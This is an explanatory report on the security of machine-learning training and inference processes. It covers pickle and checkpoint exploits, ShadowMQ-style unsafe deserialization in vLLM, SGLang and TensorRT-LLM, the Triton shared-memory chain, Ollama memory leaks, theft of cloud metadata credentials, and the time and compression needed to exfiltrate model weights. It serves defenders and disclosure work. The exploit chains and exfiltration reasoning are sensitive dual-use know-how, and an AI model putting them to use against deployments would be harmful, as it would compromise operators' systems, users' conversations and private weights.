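# What an attacker gains by running code inside a machine-learning process

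## What a machine-learning process holds and how outsiders get code into it

Organisations train and run AI models with ordinary programs, mostly written in Python with a library such as PyTorch. A training program reads data in batches and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that training can resume after a crash. A serving program, or inference engine, loads the finished weights and uses them to answer users' requests. Common inference engines include vLLM, SGLang and Triton.

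Machine-learning programs have security flaws, as all software does. The worst flaws allow arbitrary code execution, meaning that a remote attacker can make the program run instructions of their choosing. The running program that executes these instructions is called the host process. The attacker's gain depends on what the host process could already read, write and connect to, which tends to be a lot for machine-learning processes. They hold weights, users' prompts or training data, and passwords to other systems, and they often run on expensive machines with wide network access.

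### From the process to the cloud account

Several layers each partly isolate the code, and the innermost is the process itself. The operating system gives every process a private region of memory and runs it under a user account, whose permissions decide which files it may open. This keeps one user's programs out of another user's memory. But within a single process, a library, a model's helper script and an intruder's instructions all share the same memory and permissions. Even two processes under one account are poorly separated. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that on Linux one can often read the other's environment variables, the settings (frequently including passwords) that a program receives when it starts.

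Most machine-learning programs run in containers, which package a program with a restricted view of the machine that normally hides the files and processes of other containers. But all the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, and a machine-learning container usually also needs direct access to the graphics processors (GPUs), large shared folders of weights or data, and outgoing network connections. A flaw in the kernel or the GPU driver can let code escape the container. PyTorch warns in its security notes for TorchServe, an inference engine it no longer maintains, that running in a container "does not guarantee isolation" from an untrusted model archive.

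Kubernetes, the usual software for running containers across many machines, groups one or more containers into a pod. The containers in a pod share a network address and can share folders. Each pod runs on one machine, called a node. Code in an ordinary pod does not control the node, but anyone who gains administrator rights on the node controls every pod there and can read the pods' memory and passwords. The node also has its own credential for communicating with the rest of the system.

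A cluster is a group of nodes under common management. Its control interface accepts commands such as "start this pod" or "show me this stored password", and checks each one against the role of the account that sent it. Unless the operator turns this off, Kubernetes places a service-account token in each pod, which the pod can use to identify itself to the interface. The token's default role permits very little. The cluster's internal network is much more open, because any pod can connect to any other unless operators write rules to restrict it. According to OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector class*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, a compromised vLLM pod could scan the internal network and interact with other pods.

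The outermost layer is the cloud account, which includes storage buckets, databases and the right to rent more machines. The cloud provider checks credentials on every call, so running on a machine in the account does not by itself give code access to these. But the machine usually has a role, and any program on the machine can get temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service, an address reachable only from that machine. Providers offer settings that block containers from reaching this service. If the operator has not used them, code in a pod can get from the innermost layer to the outermost with one request.

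### What the process can read and use

The table lists what typical processes have within reach. Real deployments vary, and a careful operator will have removed several of these items.

| Item | Serving process | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | In GPU memory, and in main memory during loading; with a large model, each worker may hold only a part | The same, plus the extra state needed to resume training |
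| Content | Users' prompts and the model's replies | Batches of training data |
| Environment variables | Model-hub tokens, cloud keys, database passwords | The same, plus keys for experiment-tracking services |
| Mounted tokens | A service-account token | The same, sometimes with rights to start further jobs |
| Storage buckets | Model files, often request logs | Datasets and checkpoints, with write access for saving |
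| Metadata service | Temporary credentials for the machine's cloud role | The same |
| Network links | Other workers that serve the same model | All the other workers in the run |

Encryption protects little of this from code running inside the process. Prompts may be encrypted as they cross the internet, and weights may be encrypted on disk, but the process needs both in decrypted form to use them, so an intruder's code can read them there.

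Credentials also end up on machines where the operator did not put them. When vLLM runs across several machines with Ray, a program for spreading Python work over a cluster, it copies nearly every environment variable from the main process to the workers. According to vLLM's guide, these can include Hugging Face tokens, cloud storage keys and internal service tokens. A cloud key that a company deliberately kept on its front-end machine would therefore be on each GPU worker too. The maintainers regard a Ray cluster as a single trust domain, where anyone who can run code on one machine is trusted on all of them. Operators who disagree can list the variables that vLLM should not copy.

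An attacker running code inside the process can reach all of these items without exploiting a second flaw. The operating system, the cluster and the cloud provider grant access based on the process's identity, such as its user, token or role, so they cannot distinguish the developer's code from code that arrived in a malicious file. The attacker needs another flaw only to do something the process itself is not permitted to do, such as taking over the node from inside an ordinary container.

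A few programs restrict permissions internally. TorchServe has a setting that hides chosen environment variables from its worker processes. When the security firm Kroll used code planted in a model to try to read hidden variables, the attempts failed.

### A serving pod, worked through

Suppose an attacker gets code running in the inference engine of a company that serves a chat model from one pod. The pod has a hub token in an environment variable because it downloads the weights at start-up from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models. Its cloud role can read and write the bucket where the company keeps its models and request logs. The pod also has a service-account token in a file, because nobody has changed the Kubernetes default.

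If an engineer created the hub token with write access to everything the company has on the hub, the intruder can download every private model and upload altered versions under the company's name. A read-only token for a single model would only let them download weights they can already read from memory. It would be safer still for a separate short-lived container to download the model and exit, so that the inference engine never receives a token.

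The storage role also lets the intruder read the company's other models and its old request logs, which may include prompts from people who have not used the service for months. If the intruder can write to storage, they can replace a model file that other machines will load, and if the format can carry code, the code will run on those machines too. *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, from the software company JFrog, describes how someone who can write to a model registry, the store from which an organisation's systems fetch approved models, can reach data scientists' computers and automated build machines without attacking them directly. A role limited to reading one folder would have exposed only the model that the pod serves, and a separate collector can send out the logs. Expiry dates on the temporary credentials offer limited protection, because the planted code can request new ones for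 as long as it runs.

What an intruder can do with the service-account token depends on the account's permissions, which somebody else may have set. With the default role, the token is nearly useless. But pods in the same part of a cluster often share an account, so if a colleague let that account read stored secrets for a monitoring tool, the chat model's pod can read them too. Permission to create pods is more dangerous, because an intruder can start a new pod with access to the node's own disk unless the cluster forbids such pods. An inference engine rarely needs to call the control interface, so its pod can usually run without the token. The intruder would then have the pod's network connections but no credentials for the cluster.

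Even with all three items narrowed, the intruder still has access to the weights in memory, the prompts and replies that pass through, and the GPU. No permission setting can remove this access, because the process needs it to work. Limits on egress (traffic leaving the machine or cluster) can at most make the weights, prompts and replies harder to copy out.

### Five ways in

Malicious model files are the route most specific to machine learning. Some file formats contain instructions as well as numbers, and loading the file runs those instructions. A model on a hub may also come with separate Python files, which the loading program is supposed to run only if the user has agreed to trust remote code. Some software has bypassed this choice. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports that several importers in NeMo, NVIDIA's framework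 for building language models, had the option permanently switched on. *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes a similar fault in vLLM, where two of its model files ran code from model repositories even when the user had explicitly refused.

Other intruders use an interface that requires no login. Job schedulers and management interfaces are built to run things on request, so an attacker who reaches one without a login may not need to exploit a flaw. In 2024, Kroll's researchers registered their own model archive through TorchServe's management interface, which then had no login by default, and the archive's Python code ran on the server. (Version 0.11.1 turned logins on.) vLLM has an optional API key, but it covers only some of the server's addresses, and requests to pause the server or update the model's weights can go through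 without it. A development mode also lets callers run arbitrary procedures on the engine. According to the guide, operators should never enable it in production. Ray also lacks a login, which has caused a dispute.

Workers that share a model or a training run constantly exchange messages. Some programs unpack these messages from a format that can carry code, or run the commands they receive, so anyone who can reach the right network port can pose as a worker and send code to run.

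Memory errors are an older kind of flaw, in which a program writes past the end of the space it has set aside. An attacker can use a carefully built input to exploit the mistake and take control of the process. Python mostly prevents such errors, but the fast numerical code beneath it is largely C++, which does not.

The last way in is a compromised package. A training or serving program imports many outside libraries, and each runs with the program's full permissions. If an attacker takes over one library's release process, the next routine update delivers the attacker's code. JFrog compares loading a model in an unsafe format to installing a package that runs a script after installation. In both cases, the victim runs the attacker's code by performing an ordinary step.

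### Pickle, safetensors and restricted loading

The unsafe format is usually pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python runs with a small interpreter. To rebuild a complicated object, the interpreter imports a class or function named in the file, and a later instruction calls it with arguments that also come from the file. In a legitimate model file, the function assembles a table of numbers. But the format doesn't restrict which functions a file can name, so a file can also name the function that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs during loading, before the program has a model to inspect.

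*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among the publishers. The count excludes older repositories. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. However, publishers who convert a model to a safer format often leave the pickle copy beside it, as *PickleBall* (2025) points out, so a download from such a repository does not show that anyone loaded the pickle.

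Safetensors, a format Hugging Face introduced in 2022, removes this problem because its files contain only a short header followed by numbers, with no instructions to execute. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes the format as preventing code execution entirely, but this protection does not cover Python scripts that come with the model or bugs in the program that reads the header.

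Scanners partly protect people who still need pickle. They inspect a file before anyone loads it, mostly by looking for the names of suspicious functions, but harmless models sometimes use the same functions, which makes malicious files hard to distinguish. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. They also found that a file can hide a function's name from existing scanners by altering one of Python's lookup tables and then using that table. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their tests with a false alarm rate of 0.7%, but they built the benchmark themselves.

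PyTorch instead changed the interpreter. Its restricted loading, the setting `weights_only=True`, accepts pickle files but blocks any imports they specify and calls only a short list of functions needed to rebuild plain weights. It became the default in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer Mikayla Gawarecki explained that the default changed because pickle can import and run arbitrary functions, and cited an incident in which an intern at ByteDance planted code in model checkpoints. Some legitimate files no longer load under the restriction. When this happens, PyTorch's error message offers the old behaviour as one option, with a warning to use it only for files from trusted sources. For old checkpoints that contain a whole model object rather than just its weights, PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* page recommends turning the restriction off. All loaders of this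 general kind reject some legitimate files. PickleBall's own version rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, according to Qin and colleagues.

In April 2025 it became public that the restriction could fail because of a flaw, CVE-2025-32434. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered the flaw, and a colleague had noticed that restricted loading still accepted files in a separate format, TorchScript, which stores PyTorch programs for a different engine to run. The abstract of their conference talk, InfoconDB's *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, describes how they found several weaknesses in that engine and eventually achieved code execution. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) entry gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to and including 2.5.1 as affected.

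Unrestricted loading was already known to be dangerous, and PyTorch's documentation recommended the restricted setting as the remedy. The flaw mattered mainly because, as the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) entry explains, it exposed the people who had followed that advice. Changing a setting could not protect them, so they had to upgrade to version 2.6.0. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a second-hand summary of the talk, adds that some projects had pinned their PyTorch version and stayed exposed long after the fix.

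A second vulnerability, a memory error, followed in January 2026. A checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory during a restricted load, for example by declaring more numbers than it contained. *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, describes the result as possible code execution "in the context of the victim's process" and lists 2.10.0 as the fixed version. Cherny had reported the same kind of mismatch in December 2025, and she writes that PyTorch closed her report as out of scope on 29 January, two days after the advisory came out. If the two reports describe the same flaw, as their wording suggests, users of 2.10.0 are safer than her article implies.

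Restricted loading is still a large improvement over plain pickle, because an attacker now needs a bug to run code, which the pickle format itself allows. But PyTorch's developers no longer present it as simply safe. They added its limits to their security policy in October 2025, and they acknowledge in the current documentation that memory corruption "might still be possible".

### Who is responsible for isolation

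The maintainers of these programs consistently hold that much of what outsiders call a vulnerability is not one. The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 states that "models are programs", equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code, and advises loading such models in a sandbox. According to the policy, PyTorch's features for communication between machines have no authorisation check, for the sake of speed, so anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. The maintainers do not count any of this as a flaw in PyTorch.

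vLLM builds on PyTorch and takes over its assumptions. Its guide describes all traffic between nodes as insecure by default and tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. vLLM's *Security Policy* reflects the same view in its grading: a flaw that needs a multi-machine setup or privileged network access normally ranks as high, with critical reserved for attacks that need no such foothold. In one case the maintainers declined to repair a code-execution flaw between machines, because it affected only an older engine that was already off by default and the repair was invasive. They recommended a secure network instead, as OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* entry records.

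There is a fair argument for leaving out login checks between GPUs, because checking every message would slow communication and an operator can isolate a network once for all the software on it. Some vendors isolate the network for their customers. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) bulletin states that Red Hat's products restrict vLLM nodes to an isolated network by default.

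Security researchers reply that many deployments do not meet the condition. The best numbers are for Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, which has no built-in login. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 Ollama hosts open to the internet over 293 days, with a persistent core of 23,000. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for a year and saw 152,137 addresses in total, of which 16,059 answered on the last day, the better guide to how many are open at once. They also checked five known flaws and found that at most 2.9% of the addresses with an affected version ever upgraded in place. They warn against applying their results to vLLM, which people install and configure differently. An open Ollama server does not by itself let a visitor run code, but the scans show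 that thousands of operators put an inference server without a login on the public internet and leave it there.

One vLLM feature let operators specify a private address for traffic between machines, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* entry explains that PyTorch still listened on every network interface by default. Operators who set a private address could therefore still be exposed.

An isolated network does little against a bad model file or a compromised package, because that code starts inside the network. PyTorch's policy recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox. Cherny gives similar advice and adds that untrusted models should never load on a system with production credentials. An inference engine that fetches its model at start-up, with the company's tokens already in its environment, breaks that rule if the model turns out to be untrustworthy.

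## Inference engines: what is exposed when vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM or Triton is compromised

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so an inference engine splits the weights across several GPUs and runs as a group of processes that exchange messages. Many of the flaws researchers have found in these engines since 2024 are in how a process handles those messages. What an intruder gains depends partly on which process they enter and how much the other processes trust it.

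### How an engine divides the work

A user's request first reaches the front end, a web server that checks the API key (if the operator has set one) and converts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments a model works with. A scheduler then groups tokens from many users into batches, because a GPU can process many requests together almost as fast as one. Worker processes, usually one per GPU, do the calculation, each holding part of the weights. They produce the reply one token at a time, and the engine turns the tokens back into text.

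In *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), LMSYS, the non-profit that hosts SGLang, timed the start-up of a trillion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Each GPU received 120 GB of weights, and loading them from disk took about 495 seconds, or 94% of the start-up time. Restarting to install a security fix therefore interrupts service for several minutes unless spare GPUs can take over, which gives operators a reason to delay the fix.

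An intruder in the front end can read every prompt and reply as plain text. The workers only see tokens, but the table for converting tokens to text comes with the model, so an intruder in a worker can read the conversations too. When workers split a model this way, each normally takes part in every request, so an intruder in one worker can follow all the users. That worker holds only its share of the weights, though, about an eighth in LMSYS's example. To collect the rest, the intruder has to enter the other workers or make them send their parts.

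Processes on the same machine can exchange data through shared memory, but processes on separate machines need the network. Many engines use a messaging library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it, which can run code contained in the message. Anyone who can send a message to a socket that is read with this function can therefore run code in the receiving process.

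Suppose an intruder controls a machine that distributes work to seven others, and these workers unpickle whatever it sends. The intruder sends code instead of a batch of tokens, and each worker runs it while unpacking the message. The intruder needs no password for the workers because they already accept messages from the first machine. Using a data-only format, such as JSON or msgpack, would prevent this. The first machine could still send misleading tasks, but unpacking them would not run code.

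### ShadowMQ: one unsafe pattern in six projects

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models, unpickled messages from a network socket that required no login (CVE-2024-50050). Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. Oligo's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, reports nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had the same weakness.

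Oligo traced part of this to copying. The vulnerable SGLang file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both. SGLang's package page openly credits vLLM and five other projects for designs and code. The copying that Oligo documents starts with vLLM, and Oligo gives no evidence that vLLM took its code from Meta, although The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, calls Meta's flaw the root cause. vLLM and Meta may have independently chosen the same convenient function. Oligo notes that documentation rarely mentions the function's risks.

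Oligo filmed code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. Its public evidence for the other engines is their source code. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet and judged that some clearly belonged to production inference servers. It identified the sockets by the greeting ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens. That greeting doesn't show whether the program behind the socket unpickles its messages, so the figure is not a count of vulnerable engines. Oligo says an attacker could go on to run code across a cluster, steal models and secrets, or mine cryptocurrency.

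The table combines Oligo's account with later reports. DigiconAsia, a technology news site, supplies the version number for TensorRT-LLM.

| Project | Identifier | Repair status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | The newer V1 engine, the default, avoids the flaw; the maintainers left it in the older V0 engine |
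| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | NVIDIA added a check on each message; fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Modular replaced pickle with msgpack |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, then others | Version 0.5.10 fixed these two; similar flaws followed |

Oligo lists vLLM as fixed, but vLLM's maintainers declined to fix this flaw in the V0 engine, so anyone who switched back to V0 is still exposed.

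The fixes also differ in strength. NVIDIA's check uses a secret key shared between processes. The sender computes a code from the message and the key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. This blocks network attackers who don't have the key. An intruder who controls a process that holds the key can still compute valid codes for malicious messages, so the check does less to stop an attack from spreading between workers. Removing pickle, as Meta and Modular did, protects against both kinds of attacker.

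### SGLang's repeated repairs

Oligo described SGLang's fixes as incomplete in November 2025, and in February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the same pattern in two more components. One is a broker that passes on image and video generation jobs. It started automatically with SGLang's generation server and accepted connections from any network the machine was on, regardless of the setting that should have restricted this. The other receives data from machines that process images separately from the language model. Both flaws could be exploited only if the operator had switched on the relevant feature, so an ordinary text-only server was not exposed to either.

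Stepansky wrote working exploits for both and shared them with CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Orca knew of no real attacks when it published. It says a compromise "could expose" weights, inference data and API credentials. Orca bases this judgement on where companies usually run SGLang and does not describe extracting any of them.

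The maintainers did not answer, so Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC wrote a patch himself. It restricted the broker to connections from its own machine and switched its messages to msgpack. But the program fell back to pickle if a message failed to unpack as msgpack, and an attacker can easily send such a message. Orca therefore regarded the connection limit as the effective part of the patch. CERT/CC later listed SGLang 0.5.10 as fixing both flaws.

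Orca had counted more than 20 places where SGLang unpickled data, and other researchers kept finding dangerous ones. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), published in May, describes one in a scheduler that accepted pickled messages from any network by default once the operator had enabled multimodal generation. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published in July, describes another in an optional backup system for models whose parts are spread over many GPUs.

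Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more flaws. By then SGLang had added a filter that blocked certain functions when it unpickled data, but the list was incomplete, and an attacker could use a function missing from it. PyTorch's restricted loading avoids this problem by allowing only listed functions. Another of the flaws revealed API keys to visitors if the operator had set only an administrator's key.

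One of the July flaws lets an attacker obtain the model without running code. If the operator has not set an API key, a visitor can use two of the server's built-in functions to make it send out all its weights. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) records that demonstration code exists, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) lists every version up to 0.5.15 as affected.

CERT/CC notes that the maintainers had begun moving SGLang to msgpack, but the setting that allows pickle between processes was still on by default in late July. SGLang reached version 1.0.0 by December 2026. Its package page does not mention the July flaws, so operators should check that setting and keep the engine's internal ports off any network they do not control.

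### Triton: from an error message to control of the server

Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose inference server, runs models from many frameworks through components called backends. In its Python backend, C++ code handles requests and a separate process runs the model. The two communicate through a named region of shared memory. Other backends use the Python backend for some of their work, so a flaw in it can also affect servers whose models are set up to run on those backends.

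*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in August 2025, describes how an attacker without a login could combine several small flaws in Triton's Python backend. An unusually large request triggered an error message that included the full name of the backend's private shared-memory region. Triton also lets users name a shared-memory region for their inputs and outputs, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network, but it did not check whether the region belonged to the user. An attacker could therefore supply the leaked name and read and write the backend's private memory through ordinary requests.

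That memory contains pointers, which tell the program where to find other data, and a queue of messages between the two processes. An attacker can change a pointer to make the backend access memory outside the region. They can also corrupt the program by forging messages. Wiz named both as routes to code execution but withheld the details of the last step. NVIDIA says, in a description reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), that a successful attack "might lead to" code execution.

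The last step has some independent support. At Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers attack widely used products, an entrant used a forged message of this kind to write past the end of a buffer. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) explains that an attacker can combine this flaw with others to run code as root, the account with full administrator rights.

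Wiz lists four consequences of a Triton takeover: stolen models, exposure of users' data, altered replies and attacks on other systems in the organisation's network. It does not report carrying out any of them. The first three are still safe predictions, because an inference server has to hold the weights, read the inputs and write the outputs. The fourth depends on the server's credentials and network access. NVIDIA fixed the chain (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) in Triton 25.07, 81 days after Wiz reported it.

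### A video link and a chat template

An attack on vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, also began with an overly detailed error message. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which address to target. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error that contained a memory address, which reduced the possibilities from about four billion to about eight. The attacker then sent a link to a specially made video. vLLM downloaded it, and a bug in the bundled decoder caused data to be written past the end of the space reserved for the picture. Because the attacker now knew roughly where things were in memory, they could use this overflow to run commands on the server.

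The attack works only if the engine serves a model that accepts video, and only on versions from 0.8.3 to 0.14.0. Setting vLLM's optional API key did not prevent the attack, because one of the affected addresses processed requests before checking the key.

OSV's entry includes a worked exploit, so the claim of code execution is well supported. The entry does not record what the finders could read or reach afterwards. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because exploiting it requires no login or action by the victim, and predicts "full compromise of the affected system". That prediction is too broad for an engine in a well-configured container, because the attacker would still have to escape the container to reach the node.

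Isolating the network between workers, which vLLM's maintainers recommend, prevents outsiders from carrying out ShadowMQ-style attacks. It does not stop the video attack, because the malicious link arrives through the public interface as a normal request, so operators had to upgrade or stop accepting video.

Exploiting CVE-2026-5760, a vulnerability in SGLang, requires more action from the victim. According to CERT/CC, the attacker puts code in the chat template of a GGUF model file. A chat template arranges messages into the layout a model expects, and SGLang filled it in with a tool that can run Python code, without turning on the tool's restricted mode. The code ran with the SGLang service's permissions after the operator loaded the malicious model and someone then sent a request to the server's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query.

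GGUF files do not use pickle, so people who had avoided pickle were still exposed. The Hacker News (2026) notes that a similar template flaw in the llama_cpp_python package became known in 2024, and that vLLM fixed a weakness in the same area in late 2025. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* records that SGLang's fix came nine days after the April 2026 disclosure and is in version 0.5.11. CERT/CC describes host compromise, lateral movement and data theft only as potential results.

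### What lies in a serving process's memory

These reports focus on how to get code running and describe only in general terms what the code would find. Better evidence comes from an Ollama flaw that only lets an attacker read memory. *Bleeding Llama* (May 2026), by the data security company Cyera, explains the flaw, CVE-2026-7482. An attacker uploads a model file that declares far more numbers than it contains. When Ollama converts the model to a more compact form, it reads past the end of the uploaded data and copies whatever comes next in memory into the new model file. The attacker then uses Ollama's own publishing function to send that file to a server they control. The attack takes three requests and requires no login.

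Cyera lists several kinds of data that an attacker can obtain this way:

- users' prompts and chat messages, including the conversations of other users
- system prompts, the instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation starts
- environment variables, with any API keys, tokens and other secrets in them

*Bleeding Llama* (2026), GCVE's repost of a summary of Cyera's technical article, presents all three as findings. The contracts, customer data and proprietary code that Cyera also mentions are examples of what people might have typed in. Tools can also put such material in the server's memory. Cyera's Dor Attias told The Hacker News that engineers often connect Ollama to coding assistants such as Claude Code, whose tool output then passes through that memory. That output can include the contents of files that nobody meant to share with the model's operator.

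The number of affected servers is less certain. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 are on the public internet, far more than the 16,059 addresses in Xu and colleagues' last daily scan, but doesn't explain how it counted. Cyera also writes that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. According to the official record of the flaw in GCVE (2026), it listens only on its own machine unless the operator changes a setting, as many do. The record showed no known exploitation when GCVE listed it. Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw.

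Code execution in a serving process exposes at least as much as the Ollama leak. That flaw gives an attacker whatever happens to be stored in memory after the uploaded file at that moment. An attacker running code in the process can search all of its memory, use its files and credentials, keep recording new conversations as they arrive, and change the replies.

vLLM and SGLang divide their work among more processes, so the exact contents of each will differ from Ollama's. But prompts have to pass through some process in every engine. After a break-in, an operator can replace the leaked keys. The leaked conversations stay leaked, and unless the operator keeps logs, it may be impossible to work out which users to warn.

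### How quickly attackers act

In April 2026, an attacker tried to exploit a flaw in LMDeploy, an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw was published on GitHub's main advisory page. The security company Sysdig observed the attempt on a vulnerable server it had set up as a trap (*CVE-2026-33626*, 2026). No exploit code was public, and Sysdig concludes that the advisory alone contained enough detail to build an attack.

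The LMDeploy flaw let an attacker make the server send requests on their behalf (server-side request forgery), but it did not allow code execution. LMDeploy accepts links to images, and it fetched them without checking whether the address belonged to a private network. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the maintainers' warning that this exposed cloud metadata services and internal networks.

In eight minutes, the attacker sent ten requests, first asking for the machine's cloud credentials and then testing whether databases and a second web service were running on the same machine. They also had the server contact an outside address, which would confirm that it could reach the internet. One request went to a management function that disconnects two linked engines. Large LMDeploy installations can use one engine to read the prompt and another to write the reply. Anyone who knew the name of a connected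 engine could have cut the link and interrupted service.

The maintainers published the advisory on their project's own page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig measures the time to attack from a later date because such pages are hard to search. Even three and a half days would have been too short for an operator who installs updates once a month. The evidence is a single session against a decoy, so no company is known to have lost data. Sysdig suggests that language models help attackers turn advisories into exploits quickly, which is plausible, but it does not show that this attacker used one.

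Attackers have tested Ollama for the same kind of weakness. In *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*, Zenity Labs reports that its decoy servers recorded such attempts over three weeks in spring 2026. The attackers asked the server to download a model from their own web address, then watched for the server to contact them.

Sysdig's main recommendation is to require the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, which issues credentials only to a caller that has first obtained a session token. LMDeploy's image loader can only fetch pages, so it cannot send the kind of request that gets a token. Code running inside the engine can send that request, so defending against an intruder with code execution depends on Sysdig's second recommended setting, which prevents containers from reaching the metadata service over their usual network connection.

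## Copying model weights out: size, network limits and hardware isolation

An intruder running code in an inference engine can read the model's weights, but to use the model elsewhere they have to copy the weights to a machine of their own. This is harder than stealing a cloud key, which is a few dozen characters long and fits in one small message. The weights of a large model can exceed a terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes, and sending that much data takes long enough that the defender may notice.

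Theft is a concern only when the weights are private, since anyone can download an open-weight model from a hub. But companies often adapt open-weight models with their own data and usually keep the adapted weights private.

### Where the weights are

The weights are stored in a checkpoint, a set of files on a disk or in a storage bucket. When the engine starts, it reads the files into main memory and copies the weights to GPU memory, where they stay while the model runs. Operating systems often keep recently read files in spare main memory, so parts of the checkpoint may remain there too. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, although the speaker expects this to become rarer.

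When eight workers share a model, each holds only about an eighth of the weights. Engines usually give each GPU a slice of every layer, so one worker's share will not run as a smaller model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole.

The split often protects less than this suggests, because each worker typically opens the whole checkpoint itself and keeps only the weights it needs. An intruder in one worker can therefore use its user account or storage role to read the entire checkpoint without entering the other seven. The files are also more convenient to steal than the contents of GPU memory, since they come in a standard layout with the model's settings beside them. To prevent this, an operator can revoke the worker's access to the checkpoint once loading is complete, but then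 a crashed worker cannot restart without help.

A full training checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone. Adam, the most common training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter as part of the optimizer state and uses them to decide how far to move that parameter at each step. Typically, the program holds each weight once in 2 bytes for fast calculation and once in 4 bytes for precision, and each average takes another 4 bytes, for a total of 14 bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB when served at 2 bytes per parameter, but its full training checkpoint is about 980 GB.

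A thief can leave most of a training checkpoint behind, because running the model requires only the weights. The optimizer state is useful mainly for resuming the training run exactly where it stopped. A training process is still an attractive target, because it saves checkpoints repeatedly and usually has credentials for the storage that holds them.

### How long copying takes

The time to copy a file, in seconds, is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), which is ordinary in a data centre, takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

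The table applies the same formula to three model sizes. The largest is what Brown and colleagues assumed for a model similar to GPT-4, whose real size OpenAI has not published.

| Connection speed | 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes (140 GB) | 1 trillion parameters at 1 byte (1 TB) | 1.8 trillion parameters at 2 bytes (3.6 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 48 minutes |
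| 100 Mbit/s | 3 hours | 22 hours | 3.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 93 days | 333 days |

Real transfers are somewhat slower because other traffic shares the connection, but size alone still gives almost no protection on an unrestricted network. At 10 Gbit/s, an attacker would probably finish copying a 70-billion-parameter model before anyone had read the first alert. At 1 Mbit/s, the defender has about two weeks to find the intruder, or about three months if the model is 1 TB.

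### Compression and patience

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. Operators commonly compress models to a half or a quarter of their original size to make them cheaper to run, but they stop there because the compressed model has to answer users quickly and well. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can compress the weights further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to be usable on arrival as long as some extra training can repair it later.

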